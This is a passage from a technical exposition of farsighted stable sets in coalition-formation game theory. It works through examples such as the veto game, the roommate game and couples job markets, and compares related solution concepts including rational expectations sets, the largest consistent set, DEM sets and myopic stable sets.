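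Such a set cannot contain a state that gives player 3 less than 0.1, such as (0.5, 0.55, 0.05). If player 3 left, players 1 and 2 could earn only 1 instead of 1.05, and by monotonicity both would lose. Player 1 would then have less than 0.5 and would leave too. All three could then agree on (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which is in the set. The same argument applies to player 2, so in every state of the set that gives everyone something, players 2 and 3 each get at least 0.1.

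In state z, players 1 and 2 form a pair with 0.5 each and player 3 is alone. In the states just described, player 1 gets 0.5 and player 2 gets at most 0.5, so neither would move, and player 3 can do nothing alone. No state in the set dominates z, so z must be in the set.

But z cannot be in any farsighted stable set of this game. The three players can do better together, so there is a state w of the grand coalition that all of them prefer to z. By continuity, we can choose w so that if player 3 leaves it, players 1 and 2 again get 0.5 each. If z were in a farsighted stable set, w would be outside the set because w dominates z, so a chain would have to lead from w to some y in the set.

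Player 3 cannot start this chain alone, because that move leads to z, where player 3 has 0, and no chain can continue from z to another member of the set. So player 1 or player 2 is among the first movers. That player gets more in y than in w, and therefore more than in z. They could instead leave z, a move that would give everyone 0, and then join the coalition they belong to in y. So y dominates z, which contradicts internal stability.

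In the original veto game, player 1 can get anything between 0 and 1, but with any bonus δ > 0, player 1 gets more than 1 − δ. As δ shrinks to 0, every farsightedly stable payoff approaches (1, 0, 0), even though this core payoff is in no farsighted stable set when δ = 0. If player 1 can instead win alone, the game becomes oligarchic, and (1, 0, 0) is the only farsightedly stable payoff.

### Can both kinds of set exist in the same game?

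In the 2013 version of their paper, Ray and Vohra conjectured that a game with a single-payoff farsighted stable set has no farsighted stable set with several payoffs. In the published 2015 version, they say only that their analysis of simple games suggests this.

Part of the conjecture is easy to prove. Usually only one division of the players into coalitions can produce a given efficient payoff, so a separable payoff u corresponds to a single state. That state farsightedly dominates every state with different payoffs, so a farsighted stable set that contains it cannot contain any of them.

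The exception is a payoff that several coalition structures can produce. In Lucas's game, for example, partners can get 0.9 and 0.1 whether the players form their five partnerships or one coalition of everyone. A chain from another state might then end at a state outside the set that also has payoff u, so the argument no longer applies.

It is harder to determine whether a game with a separable payoff can also have a farsighted stable set containing only other payoffs. Ray and Vohra rule this out for the game where all three players together earn 6, any pair earns 3 and a single player earns 0, under the same default rule as for the perturbed veto game. They first show that the grand coalition forms in every state of a farsighted stable set of this game, and that at least one of these states gives every player a positive payoff.

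Suppose such a set contains no payoff from the interior of the core, and let x be a state in it that gives everyone something. Some player gets 3 or more in x, say player 1. Players 2 and 3 then get at most 3 between them, so they could form a pair and have at least as much as in x. From there, no chain leads to x, because only player 1 could gain and player 1 cannot break up the pair. Another state z in the set must therefore dominate that state, and player 2 or player 3 must get more in z than in x. Suppose it is player 2. There are three cases:

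- Player 1 gets 3 or more in z. Player 2 leaves x, which leaves players 1 and 3 with 3 to share. Player 1 now has less than 3 and leaves too, and then all three agree on z.
- Player 1 gets less than 3 in z, and player 3 prefers z to x. Players 2 and 3 leave x one after the other, and then all three agree on z.
- Player 1 gets less than 3 in z, and player 3 does not prefer z. Player 1 leaves z, where players 2 and 3 had more than 3 between them. Both lose, player 3 leaves as well, and then all three agree on x.

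In each case one member of the set dominates another, so the set cannot be stable.

Other classes of games also fit the conjecture. In marriage markets with strict preferences and in hedonic games with the top coalition property, every farsighted stable set contains a single payoff. Bloch and van den Nouweland found that, among two-player games with two strategies each, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one with a two-outcome farsighted stable set and the only one without a single-outcome set. *A Theory of Stable Market Segmentations* (2022) studies how a market divides into segments and finds that only sets with a single member are farsightedly stable.

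Atay, Funck and colleagues found that a single job market with couples can have both kinds of set, which refutes the conjecture if we apply it to such matching markets. Ray and Vohra's abstract states the conjecture without restriction, but their discussion concerns games with transferable utility, where it still appears to be open.

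## Checking that each move is the mover's best choice

The player who starts a farsighted chain may be counting on a later move that nobody would make, because a better one is available. Vohra and Ray illustrate this with two players and four states:

| State | Payoffs | Who can move | Where to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | Player 1 | b |
| b | (0, 0) | Player 2 | c or d |
| c | (10, 10) | Nobody | |
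| d | (0, 20) | Nobody | |

Nobody can leave c or d, so every farsighted stable set contains both. State b is outside the set because player 2 gains by leaving it. State a is outside because of the chain a → b → c, in which player 1 gets 10 instead of 1 and player 2 gets 10 instead of 0. So the only farsighted stable set is {c, d}. But at b, player 2 would choose d and get 20, leaving player 1 with 0, so player 1 should stay at a.

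Assuming that players are cautious doesn't solve the problem. Dutta and Vohra change the payoffs to (10, 20) in c and (1, 10) in d, so that player 2 now prefers c to d and player 1 should leave a. Chwe's largest consistent set still contains a, because its definition lets player 1 stay there for fear that player 2 will choose d.

Even when every mover chooses well, two players may expect different continuations from the same state. In another of Dutta and Vohra's examples, states a and b both have payoffs (1, 1, 1). Player 1 can move from a to c, and player 2 can move from b to c, where everyone gets 0. Player 3 can then choose d, with payoffs (0, 3, 3), or e, with payoffs (3, 0, 3). The farsighted stable set is {d, e}. It excludes a because player 1 expects player 3 to choose e, and it excludes b because player 2 expects player 3 to choose d, but player 3 can choose only one of them.

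### Rational expectations

To rule out both problems, Dutta and Vohra introduce an expectation. For each state, it names the next state and the coalition that will move there, or says that nobody will move. All players share the same expectation, and it depends only on the present state, not on how the players got there. From any state, the moves must eventually stop at a resting state. An expectation is rational if it meets three conditions:

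1. No coalition can gain by leaving a resting state, given what everyone expects to happen next.
2. From any other state, each coalition that moves along the expected path gets more at the end than before its move.
3. No coalition on the path has another move that would give all its members even more at the end.

The third condition is maximality. The resting states of a rational expectation form a rational expectations farsighted stable set. In the four-state example, player 2 must choose d at b, so the resting states are a, c and d. The example with player 3 has two such sets, {a, d, e} and {b, d, e}, depending on which choice everyone expects.

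Such a set need not be a farsighted stable set. The first condition covers only the moves that players expect, so one resting state may still farsightedly dominate another through a chain of moves that nobody expects.

A stronger version extends maximality to every coalition that shares a member with the expected movers, since that member could refuse to take part and join the other coalition instead. In some games, no expectation passes this test. Suppose three players each start with a payoff of 0, and any two of them can end the game, with payoffs (3, 2, 1) if 1 and 2 move, (1, 3, 2) if 2 and 3 move, and (2, 1, 3) if 1 and 3 move. Whichever pair everyone expects to move, one of its members would do better by moving with the third player, who would also gain.

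The stronger version matters in pillage games, in which a group can take wealth from others whose total wealth is less than its own. Dutta and Vohra show that the only farsighted stable set consists of the states in which one player owns everything or two players own half each. With four players, that set excludes the equal division, because players 1 and 2 can rob player 4, then player 3, and own half each. But after the first robbery the holdings are (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0), and player 1 could rob player 3 without player 2's help, then take everything from player 2. Under the stronger version, nobody can expect the pair to stay together, so player 2 has no reason to join the first robbery. The equal division is then stable too.

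### Why a single payoff passes

Dutta and Vohra proved that if every state in a farsighted stable set has payoff u, the set is also a rational expectations set, even in the stronger version. For each state outside the set, take a shortest chain into the set and let everyone expect its first move. The path they expect after that may differ from the rest of the chain, but it also ends with payoff u, so everyone who gains in the original chain still gains. Any other move also leads to u, so no coalition can do better by moving elsewhere or by stepping in.

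Every separable payoff therefore satisfies maximality, but the proof assumes that everyone expects u. When several payoffs are separable, maximality does not determine which one the players expect. For example, (2, 2, 2) and (2.9, 2.9, 0.2) are both separable in the game where any pair earns 3.

### Which sets survive in simple games

In simple games, as in all others, single-payoff sets remain stable when each move must be the mover's best choice. Main simple solutions, in which each member of a minimal winning coalition gets a fixed weight, also remain stable if, for every coalition, either that coalition or the players outside it can win. From any state outside the set, some coalition can then move directly into it, where its members get their full weights, the most the set ever gives them. This is why the three equal splits between two players in the majority game remain stable.

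The veto game's sets, which fix player 1's payoff at c, fail this check. When c = 0.6, a history-independent expectation must assign a single final division, say (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), to the state in which all three players are alone. If the grand coalition has (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), the only chains into the set start with players 2 and 3 leaving together, but player 2 won't leave because it would end up with 0.2 instead of 0.25. A state like this exists for every division we could choose.

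Dutta and Vohra found a different set that does pass in the veto game. With player 1 getting 0.6 in the grand coalition, its payoffs are

(0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2).

This is not a farsighted stable set. Player 1 could get 0.8 by leaving the first state and then forming a pair with player 2. But everyone expects the players to return to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after a breakup, so player 1 stays.

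They also proved that a set satisfying the stronger version exists in every simple game with a veto player, except possibly those in which some minimal winning coalition has three members, exactly one of whom is a veto player.

### Expectations that depend on the past

The veto game's sets fail because the players' expectations can't depend on which allocation they left. If they could, the players might agree on (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after leaving (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), and on (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) after leaving (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). Vohra and Ray (*Econometrica*, 2019) allow expectations to depend on the whole history of moves. But they apply a stricter test, absolute maximality, under which no coalition can gain by intervening, even one that shares no member with the expected movers.

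They state that a farsighted stable set passes this test if it has two properties:

- **Property A.** Suppose a player gets more in state b of the set than in state a. Then the set has a state z in which that player gets no more than in a, and everyone else gets at least as much as in b.
- **Property B.** If a coalition can secure its part of one state in the set by itself, its members do not all prefer that state to another state in the set.

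Property A makes it possible to deter interference. Suppose the players are heading for a, and a coalition interferes to reach b, which all its members prefer. The others can respond by heading for z, in which one member of the coalition is no better off than in a, so the coalition has not made all its members better off. The others are at least as well off in z as in b, so they have no reason not to do this.

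Property B is similar to internal stability under one-step dominance, but is a separate requirement because of coalitional sovereignty. A coalition may be able to obtain its part of b without being able to determine the rest of b, so its move may lead to a state outside the set.

A set with a single payoff has both properties automatically, because each player gets the same payoff in every state of the set. In simple games, every farsighted stable set has property B. If a coalition could secure its part of b and preferred b to a, it would be a winning coalition. Its members could leave a, reducing everyone's payoff to 0, and the winning coalition of b could then form. So b would farsightedly dominate a.

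The veto game's sets also have property A, since one of players 2 and 3 can always get less while the other gets more. Main simple solutions may not have it. In the game with a large party (player 4) and three small ones, player 3 gets 0 in (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3) and 1/3 in (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), but no payoff in the set gives player 3 nothing and players 1 and 2 1/3 each. Ray and Vohra show how player 3 can exploit this:

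1. Start with the grand coalition at (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64). The process must lead to (1/3, 0, 0, 2/3) or (0, 1/3, 0, 2/3), so player 3 will get 0.
2. Player 3 leaves first. Suppose the others share the 0.36 equally, which gives (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0.76).
3. The only acceptable continuation from there is for the three small parties to form a coalition, in which player 3 gets 1/3.

So the two tests give opposite verdicts on some sets:

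| Farsighted stable set | Strong maximality, no memory | Absolute maximality, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any single-payoff set | Passes | Passes |
| Veto game, player 1's payoff fixed | Fails | Passes |
| Large party and three small ones, four payoffs | Passes | Fails |

The other set in the last game, in which the large party always gets 0.1, is absolutely maximal. Every farsighted stable set of a simple game passes a weaker test, in which only the coalition whose turn it is may reconsider.

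Property B can fail outside simple games. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, players 1, 3 and 5 are in a coalition, and the only farsighted chains into the stable set start when players 1 and 2 form a pair or players 4 and 5 do. Each member of the pair that forms gets 3. If everyone expects players 1 and 2 to move, player 4 will get 0 and player 5 will get 2, so those two do better by moving first. Likewise, if everyone expects players 4 and 5 to move, players 1 and 2 do better by moving first. Neither property is necessary for absolute maximality, though, since a simpler game with five players has a farsighted stable set that lacks both and is still absolutely maximal.

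### Newton's correction

The response to interference also needs the cooperation of the player it punishes. Vohra and Ray leave that player alone with a payoff of 0 just before the last move, so accepting z leaves the player no worse off. They use a lemma that any farsighted chain can be rearranged so that each mover first breaks away alone and then moves again only at the last step, when the final state forms.

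This is the lemma to which Newton found a counterexample. The condition that restores it shows where the rearrangement can go wrong. Suppose some members of a coalition T leave. The new groups and payoffs of those left behind must not depend on:

- the groups and payoffs of players outside T before the move;
- the groups and payoffs of everyone else after the move;
- which outsiders joined the members who left.

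Without this condition, a player left behind might get little if the leavers form a new coalition but a lot if the leavers stay alone. The rearranged chain keeps the leavers alone, so a player who was willing to move in the original chain may now refuse. The condition holds under Ray and Vohra's rule from the section on farsighted moves. Under that rule, those left behind stay together and their new payoffs depend only on their old ones.

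In *Corrigendum to “Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set”*, published in *Econometrica* in July 2021, Newton (2021) writes that the lemma is false as stated but true under alternative conditions that fit the idea of coalitional sovereignty. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* list this correction but no separate reply from Ray and Vohra.

The error does not affect the single-payoff result, which needs no rearranged chains. Vohra and Ray's 2018 draft also has an argument for simple games that does not use the lemma. For other sets with several payoffs, we should check Newton's condition before relying on the theorem.

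### When one move is always enough

In some games, these complications never arise. A game satisfies Dominance Invariance if one state farsightedly dominates another exactly when it dominates that state in one step. Kimya (2022), in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance*, combines this with a second condition, No Infinite Chains, which rules out endless sequences, including cycles, in which each state dominates the one before.

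Under both conditions, the game has exactly one farsighted stable set. It is also the only one-step stable set and the largest consistent set, and any rational expectations set equals it. If there are finitely many states, we can find it with the test for a finite list from the section on nonexistence, because there are no cycles.

To see why the cautious solution agrees with the others, suppose the largest consistent set contained states x and y, with y dominating x. Something must deter the move from x to y, so the set must contain a third state that dominates y. By the same reasoning, it must contain a fourth that dominates the third, and so on without end. No Infinite Chains rules this out.

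Kimya's main example comes from a model of power struggles by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. Players have fixed amounts of political power, and part of a ruling coalition can expel the rest if it has more power than they do. Everyone wants to be in the final ruling coalition, preferably one with little total power. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 have powers 2, 1 and 1:

| Ruling coalition | Who can take over | Stable? |
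|---|---|---|
| {1} | Nobody | Yes |
| {1,2} | {1} | No |
| {1,3} | {1} | No |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2} or {1,3} | Yes |

Player 1 can't expel both of the others at once, since together they have as much power as player 1. Player 2 could help expel player 3, but player 1 would then expel player 2. Player 2 therefore refuses to help, and player 3 would refuse to help expel player 2 for the same reason. The farsighted stable set consists of {1} and {1,2,3}. Dominance Invariance holds because any chain of two or more expulsions would leave someone who helped with the first worse off. No Infinite Chains holds because the ruling coalition gets smaller with every move.

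A unique stable set can leave open which of its members the players will reach. With four players who have powers 2, 4, 6 and 8, three three-player coalitions are stable and can replace the grand coalition. Dutta and Vohra show that strong maximality selects the one with the least total power, which consists of the players with powers 2, 4 and 6.

Clubs are another example. If any member can admit any number of outsiders and nobody ever leaves, a member who could start a series of admissions can make them all at once, so every farsighted chain has a one-move equivalent.

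Few of the games in the earlier sections satisfy Dominance Invariance. The marriage market with two firms and two workers doesn't, because its two core matchings farsightedly dominate each other but neither dominates the other in one step. Kimya also proved that a TU game violates Dominance Invariance whenever some coalition has a surplus to share. For example, when two players can share 1 together and each gets 0 alone, any division that gives both of them something farsightedly dominates every other division, but no division dominates another in one step.

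## Games with no farsighted stable set

In a game that satisfies Dominance Invariance, farsighted players reach the same outcomes as players who look one step ahead. If such a game has no one-step stable set, it has no farsighted stable set either. Kimya gives the roommate game as an example.

### The roommate game with farsighted players

The payoffs are (3, 2, 0) if players 1 and 2 share a room, (0, 3, 2) if 2 and 3 share, and (2, 0, 3) if 1 and 3 share. We can treat this as a hedonic game in which everyone gets 0 if nobody shares or if all three share one room. The players can then divide into coalitions in five ways. The table covers every possible change from one division to another.

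| Start | End | Who gains | Can a chain get there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 share | 2 and 3 share | 2 and 3 | Yes, they form a pair |
| 2 and 3 share | 1 and 3 share | 1 and 3 | Yes, they form a pair |
| 1 and 3 share | 1 and 2 share | 1 and 2 | Yes, they form a pair |
| 1 and 2 share | 1 and 3 share | Only 3 | No |
| 2 and 3 share | 1 and 2 share | Only 1 | No |
| 1 and 3 share | 2 and 3 share | Only 2 | No |
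| Nobody shares, or all three do | Any pair shares | That pair | Yes, they form a pair |
| Any pair shares | Nobody shares, or all three do | Nobody | No |
| Nobody shares | All three share, or the reverse | Nobody | No |

In the three rows where only one player gains, that player is alone and has no partner to leave. The other two would lose, so neither moves first. Longer chains therefore add no dominance relations, and the three pairings form the same cycle as under one-step dominance.

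The argument for that ring rules out every set that contains a pairing. A set with no pairing also fails, because neither of the other two divisions dominates a pairing. So there is no farsighted stable set.

In Ray and Vohra's version, the grand coalition can also choose any of the three pairs' payoffs. This makes no difference, because each of those payoffs gives someone 0, and that player would never help to form the grand coalition. No chain can therefore pass through the grand coalition or end there. The game has a Harsanyi stable set, but only because under Harsanyi's definition player 1 can take away player 2's payoff from outside player 2's coalition.

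### Signs that a game may have no farsighted stable set

A ring of three does not always rule out a farsighted stable set. In the section on nonexistence, we let the three roommates also act together for 2.5 each, and the game still had no one-step stable set. But this new outcome is a farsighted stable set by itself. In every pairing, one partner gets 2 and is willing to leave, because everyone is then alone with 0 and all three agree to take 2.5.

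If every member of a coalition in state x gets at least as much in x as in state y, none of them will leave the coalition to reach y, and coalitional sovereignty prevents anyone else from breaking it up. So if y does not contain the same coalition, no farsighted chain leads from x to y. This gives a quick way to check whether a move from x to y that is ruled out under one-step dominance is also ruled out for farsighted players.

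In a cycle of three outcomes, one more dominance relation is enough to create a farsighted stable set. If a chain could lead from the pairing of 2 and 3 to the pairing of 1 and 2, the latter would dominate every other outcome and be a farsighted stable set by itself.

If a game has finitely many states, it can lack a farsighted stable set only if two things are true:

- No payoff is separable, since a separable payoff would be a farsighted stable set.
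- The farsighted arrows include an odd cycle among the states that the test for a finite list leaves over. Otherwise Richardson's theorem guarantees a set.

The majority game and the veto game have no separable payoff, but they have farsighted stable sets with several payoffs. A game with infinitely many states might have no farsighted stable set even if dominance has no cycles, because of an endless sequence of states that each dominate the earlier ones.

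### Couples looking for jobs

Couples can create a ring of the same kind in a job market. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* uses an example by Alvin Roth with two hospitals, H and K, that have one place each. Ann and Ben are a couple who will accept jobs only if Ann works at H and Ben at K. Carol's partner is not looking for work, and Carol prefers H to K. Both hospitals rank Ann first, Carol second and Ben third. There are three matchings in which nobody would rather quit:

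| Matching | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Ann at H, Ben at K | K replaces Ben with Carol, and Ann resigns |
| Carol at K | Carol moves to H, which is empty |
| Carol at H | H replaces Carol with Ann, and K hires Ben |

No chain leads the other way around the ring. For example, Ann and Ben would like to replace Carol when she works at K, but K prefers Carol to Ben and she prefers K to having no job, so Carol and K stay together and Ben cannot get his place. Any two of these matchings conflict, so a farsighted stable set can contain at most one of them. But no single one dominates both of the others, and a matching in which someone would rather quit cannot dominate any of them. This market therefore has no farsighted stable set.

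The same paper proves that a farsighted stable set in a couples market never contains exactly two matchings. Suppose it contained only μ and ν. The proof uses the rule that one matching dominates another unless the second contains a group that objects to the first, where a group is a couple with one or two hospitals. (A separate argument rules out matchings in which someone would rather quit.)

1. Since μ does not dominate ν, some groups in ν object to μ. Let these groups form, starting from μ, and call the result μ′.
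2. These groups would not go back, so μ does not dominate μ′. The other member of the set, ν, must therefore dominate it.
3. Suppose some group in μ objects to ν. Its members all prefer μ, while the groups that formed in step 1 all prefer ν, so it is still intact in μ′. It would refuse to leave, and ν could not dominate μ′.
4. So no group in μ objects to ν. But then ν dominates μ, and the set is not internally stable.

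A farsighted stable set with three or more matchings can exist even if every matching in the market is open to objections. The paper gives an example with six hospitals and five couples, in which the farsighted stable set contains three matchings. For any two of them, each contains a group that objects to the other. In Roth's ring, objections between two matchings run in only one direction.

A matching without objections is a farsighted stable set by itself, so a couples market can lack a farsighted stable set only if every matching is open to objections. Klaus and Klijn showed that a matching without objections exists if a better job for one partner is always better for the couple. Kojima, Pathak and Roth found that one also exists in large markets with few couples where people apply to few jobs. But Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim showed that there is probably none if the number of couples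 grows in proportion to the market.

### Does every TU game have a farsighted stable set?

The roommate game has no farsighted stable set because the players cannot pay one another. If each pair could freely divide its 5 units, the set of states that give two players 2.5 each would be a farsighted stable set, as in the majority game.

Ray and Vohra asked in 2015 whether every TU game has a farsighted stable set. They compared this question to the early history of one-step stable sets, when the roommate game was an easy NTU counterexample but did not settle the question for TU games. Their results suggested that the answer is yes, but did not settle it.

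Nobody appears to have answered the question since. The newest existence theorem, by Dogan and Ehlers (accepted by *Econometrica* in January 2026), covers matching markets with both myopic and farsighted people, not TU games. The theorem by Béal and colleagues covers every TU game, but only if a moving coalition sets everyone's payoffs.

A game with no farsighted stable set would have no separable payoff, so its core would have an empty interior. It would also be outside the classes of simple games that have farsighted stable sets with several payoffs. Whether such a game exists might depend on the rule for what happens to players whose partners leave.

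### The largest consistent set

When a game has no farsighted stable set, we can use a weaker solution, the oldest of which is Chwe's largest consistent set. A set V of states is consistent if it contains exactly the states x that pass the following test. Whenever a coalition can move from x to a state y, V contains a state z that gives at least one member of the coalition no more than x does, where z is either y or a state that farsightedly dominates y. The largest consistent set contains all the other consistent sets.

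It always exists, but it can be empty. There are three useful guarantees that it is not:

- **Finitely many states.** Chwe proved a result for countable collections of states, and Xue (1997), in *Nonemptiness of the largest consistent set*, extended it to uncountable ones. The set is non-empty if there is no infinite sequence of states in which each one farsightedly dominates all the earlier ones. A finite game has no such sequence, since a state would have to reappear and dominate itself.
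- **One state that dominates all the others.** As Béal and colleagues restate Xue's theorem, infinite sequences of this kind do no harm if some state farsightedly dominates every other state.
- **An existing farsighted stable set.** The largest consistent set contains every farsighted stable set. So it is non-empty in every game with a separable payoff. Under Harsanyi's rule, it is non-empty in every TU game with a surplus to share, and in the NTU games covered by the theorem of Bhattacharya and Brosi.

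In the roommate game, it contains all three pairings. Players 2 and 3 would both gain by replacing the pairing of 1 and 2 with their own, but player 3 might then leave for player 1, so player 2 could end up with nothing. This possibility is enough to deter player 2.

The largest consistent set also contains the two divisions that give everyone 0. If nobody shares, players 1 and 2 can pair up, but player 2 may then leave for player 3. Player 1 would be back at 0, so the move counts as deterred under the test. The set therefore excludes nothing.

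*Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2010) uses a version in which a coalition will move if some member gains and none loses. Only the three pairings survive in that version.

Even this stricter version can keep outcomes that are worse for everyone than another feasible outcome. In one four-player example, each player gets 5 when they split into two pairs, but would get 6 in the grand coalition. The split into pairs is still kept because one player could leave the grand coalition and get 8, leaving the other three with 4 each.

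### Keeping the set closed to outside moves

Herings and his coauthors proposed another solution, the farsightedly stable set, first for networks and then for coalitions. The couples paper calls it the DEM farsighted stable set, after its three conditions:

- **Deterrence of external deviations.** If a coalition leaves the set, some chain leads back to a member of the set that does not make the coalition better off.
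- **External stability.** From every state outside the set, a chain leads to a state inside it.
- **Minimality.** No smaller set inside it meets the first two conditions.

The set of all states meets the first two conditions because there is nothing outside it. If there are finitely many states, a DEM set exists, because we can keep looking for smaller sets that meet both conditions until there are none.

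In the roommate game, any two of the three pairings form a DEM set. Take the pairing of 1 and 2 and the pairing of 2 and 3. When 2 and 3 are paired, players 1 and 3 may want to share with each other instead. But player 1 would then leave player 3 for player 2, and player 3 would end up with 0 instead of 2. In Roth's job market, any two of the three matchings also form a DEM set.

DEM sets are not internally stable. In the example, players 2 and 3 gain by moving from one member of the set to the other, and nothing prevents this. The theory also gives three answers to a symmetrical problem, each of which leaves out one pairing for no particular reason.

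Every farsighted stable set is a DEM set, but a game can also have other DEM sets. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* describes three firms that earn 12 each if they all form one cartel and 9 each if they all act alone. If two form a cartel, they earn 8 each and the third earns 16. The three-firm cartel is a farsighted stable set by itself, but the other four ways of dividing the firms also form a DEM set. The largest consistent set contains only the three-firm cartel, so it shares no state with this second DEM set.

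### The myopic stable set

Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption of foresight in *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments*. A myopic stable set is a minimal closed set of states such that no coalition can gain by leaving it in one step, and players starting from any state outside it can get arbitrarily close to it through a series of one-step improvements.

As with DEM sets, the set of all states meets every condition apart from minimality. Demuynck and colleagues prove that a minimal set exists, even with infinitely many states, if the set of states is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limit points). The minimal set is unique if the moves available to dissatisfied coalitions vary continuously with the state. A finite game always has exactly one.

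In a finite game, the myopic stable set consists of the cycles that one-step improvements can't leave, including single states that nothing dominates. In the roommate game, it contains the three pairings. Players who start from either of the other two divisions reach one of these pairings and then cycle through all three forever.

The myopic stable set predicts which states the players will keep visiting, but it does not predict that they will stay in any one of them. In a TU game where players may split into coalitions, it equals the core whenever the core is nonempty. In the veto game it therefore selects the payoff (1, 0, 0), which belongs to no farsighted stable set. In an NTU game, it can be larger than the core. If the three roommates can also act together and get 2.5 each, that outcome is the only one in the core, but the myopic stable set also contains the three pairings, because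 no one-step improvement leads out of the ring of pairings.

### Letting players disagree

Nisan starts from a different reading of a one-step stable set, as the set of outcomes that all the players consider plausible. In Lucas's game and the roommate game, no shared set of this kind is consistent. Nisan therefore lets players disagree, and gives each of them beliefs about what the others would think if a particular outcome occurred. The beliefs must follow three rules:

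- A player considers an outcome x implausible exactly when some coalition could replace it with an outcome y that all its members prefer, and the player believes that all of them would consider y plausible if x occurred.
- Imagining a different outcome does not change the player's own beliefs.
- Each player believes that everyone follows these rules.

Nisan sketches a proof that such beliefs always exist in the TU setting of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The proof starts with the procedure used to test a finite list and continues it for as long as necessary. Everyone considers the accepted outcomes plausible and the deleted ones implausible. Each leftover outcome is dominated only by other leftover outcomes or by deleted ones, so a player can pick one of the leftovers as plausible and attribute suitable beliefs to the other players.

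The rules depend only on dominance, so they also apply to the roommate game. Suppose player 1 expects to share with player 3. Player 1 would rather share with player 2, but believes that player 2 would then leave for player 3, because both would expect to do better together. So player 1 stays with player 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 can expect to share with player 1, and player 3 with player 2. Each player's beliefs follow the rules, although at most one of the three can be right.

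The drawback is that almost any outcome can be plausible to some player. In some games, a player can consider any single outcome to be the only plausible one. Nisan says this happens because players may be badly wrong about one another, and suggests studying players whose beliefs are approximately correct, which would require probabilities.
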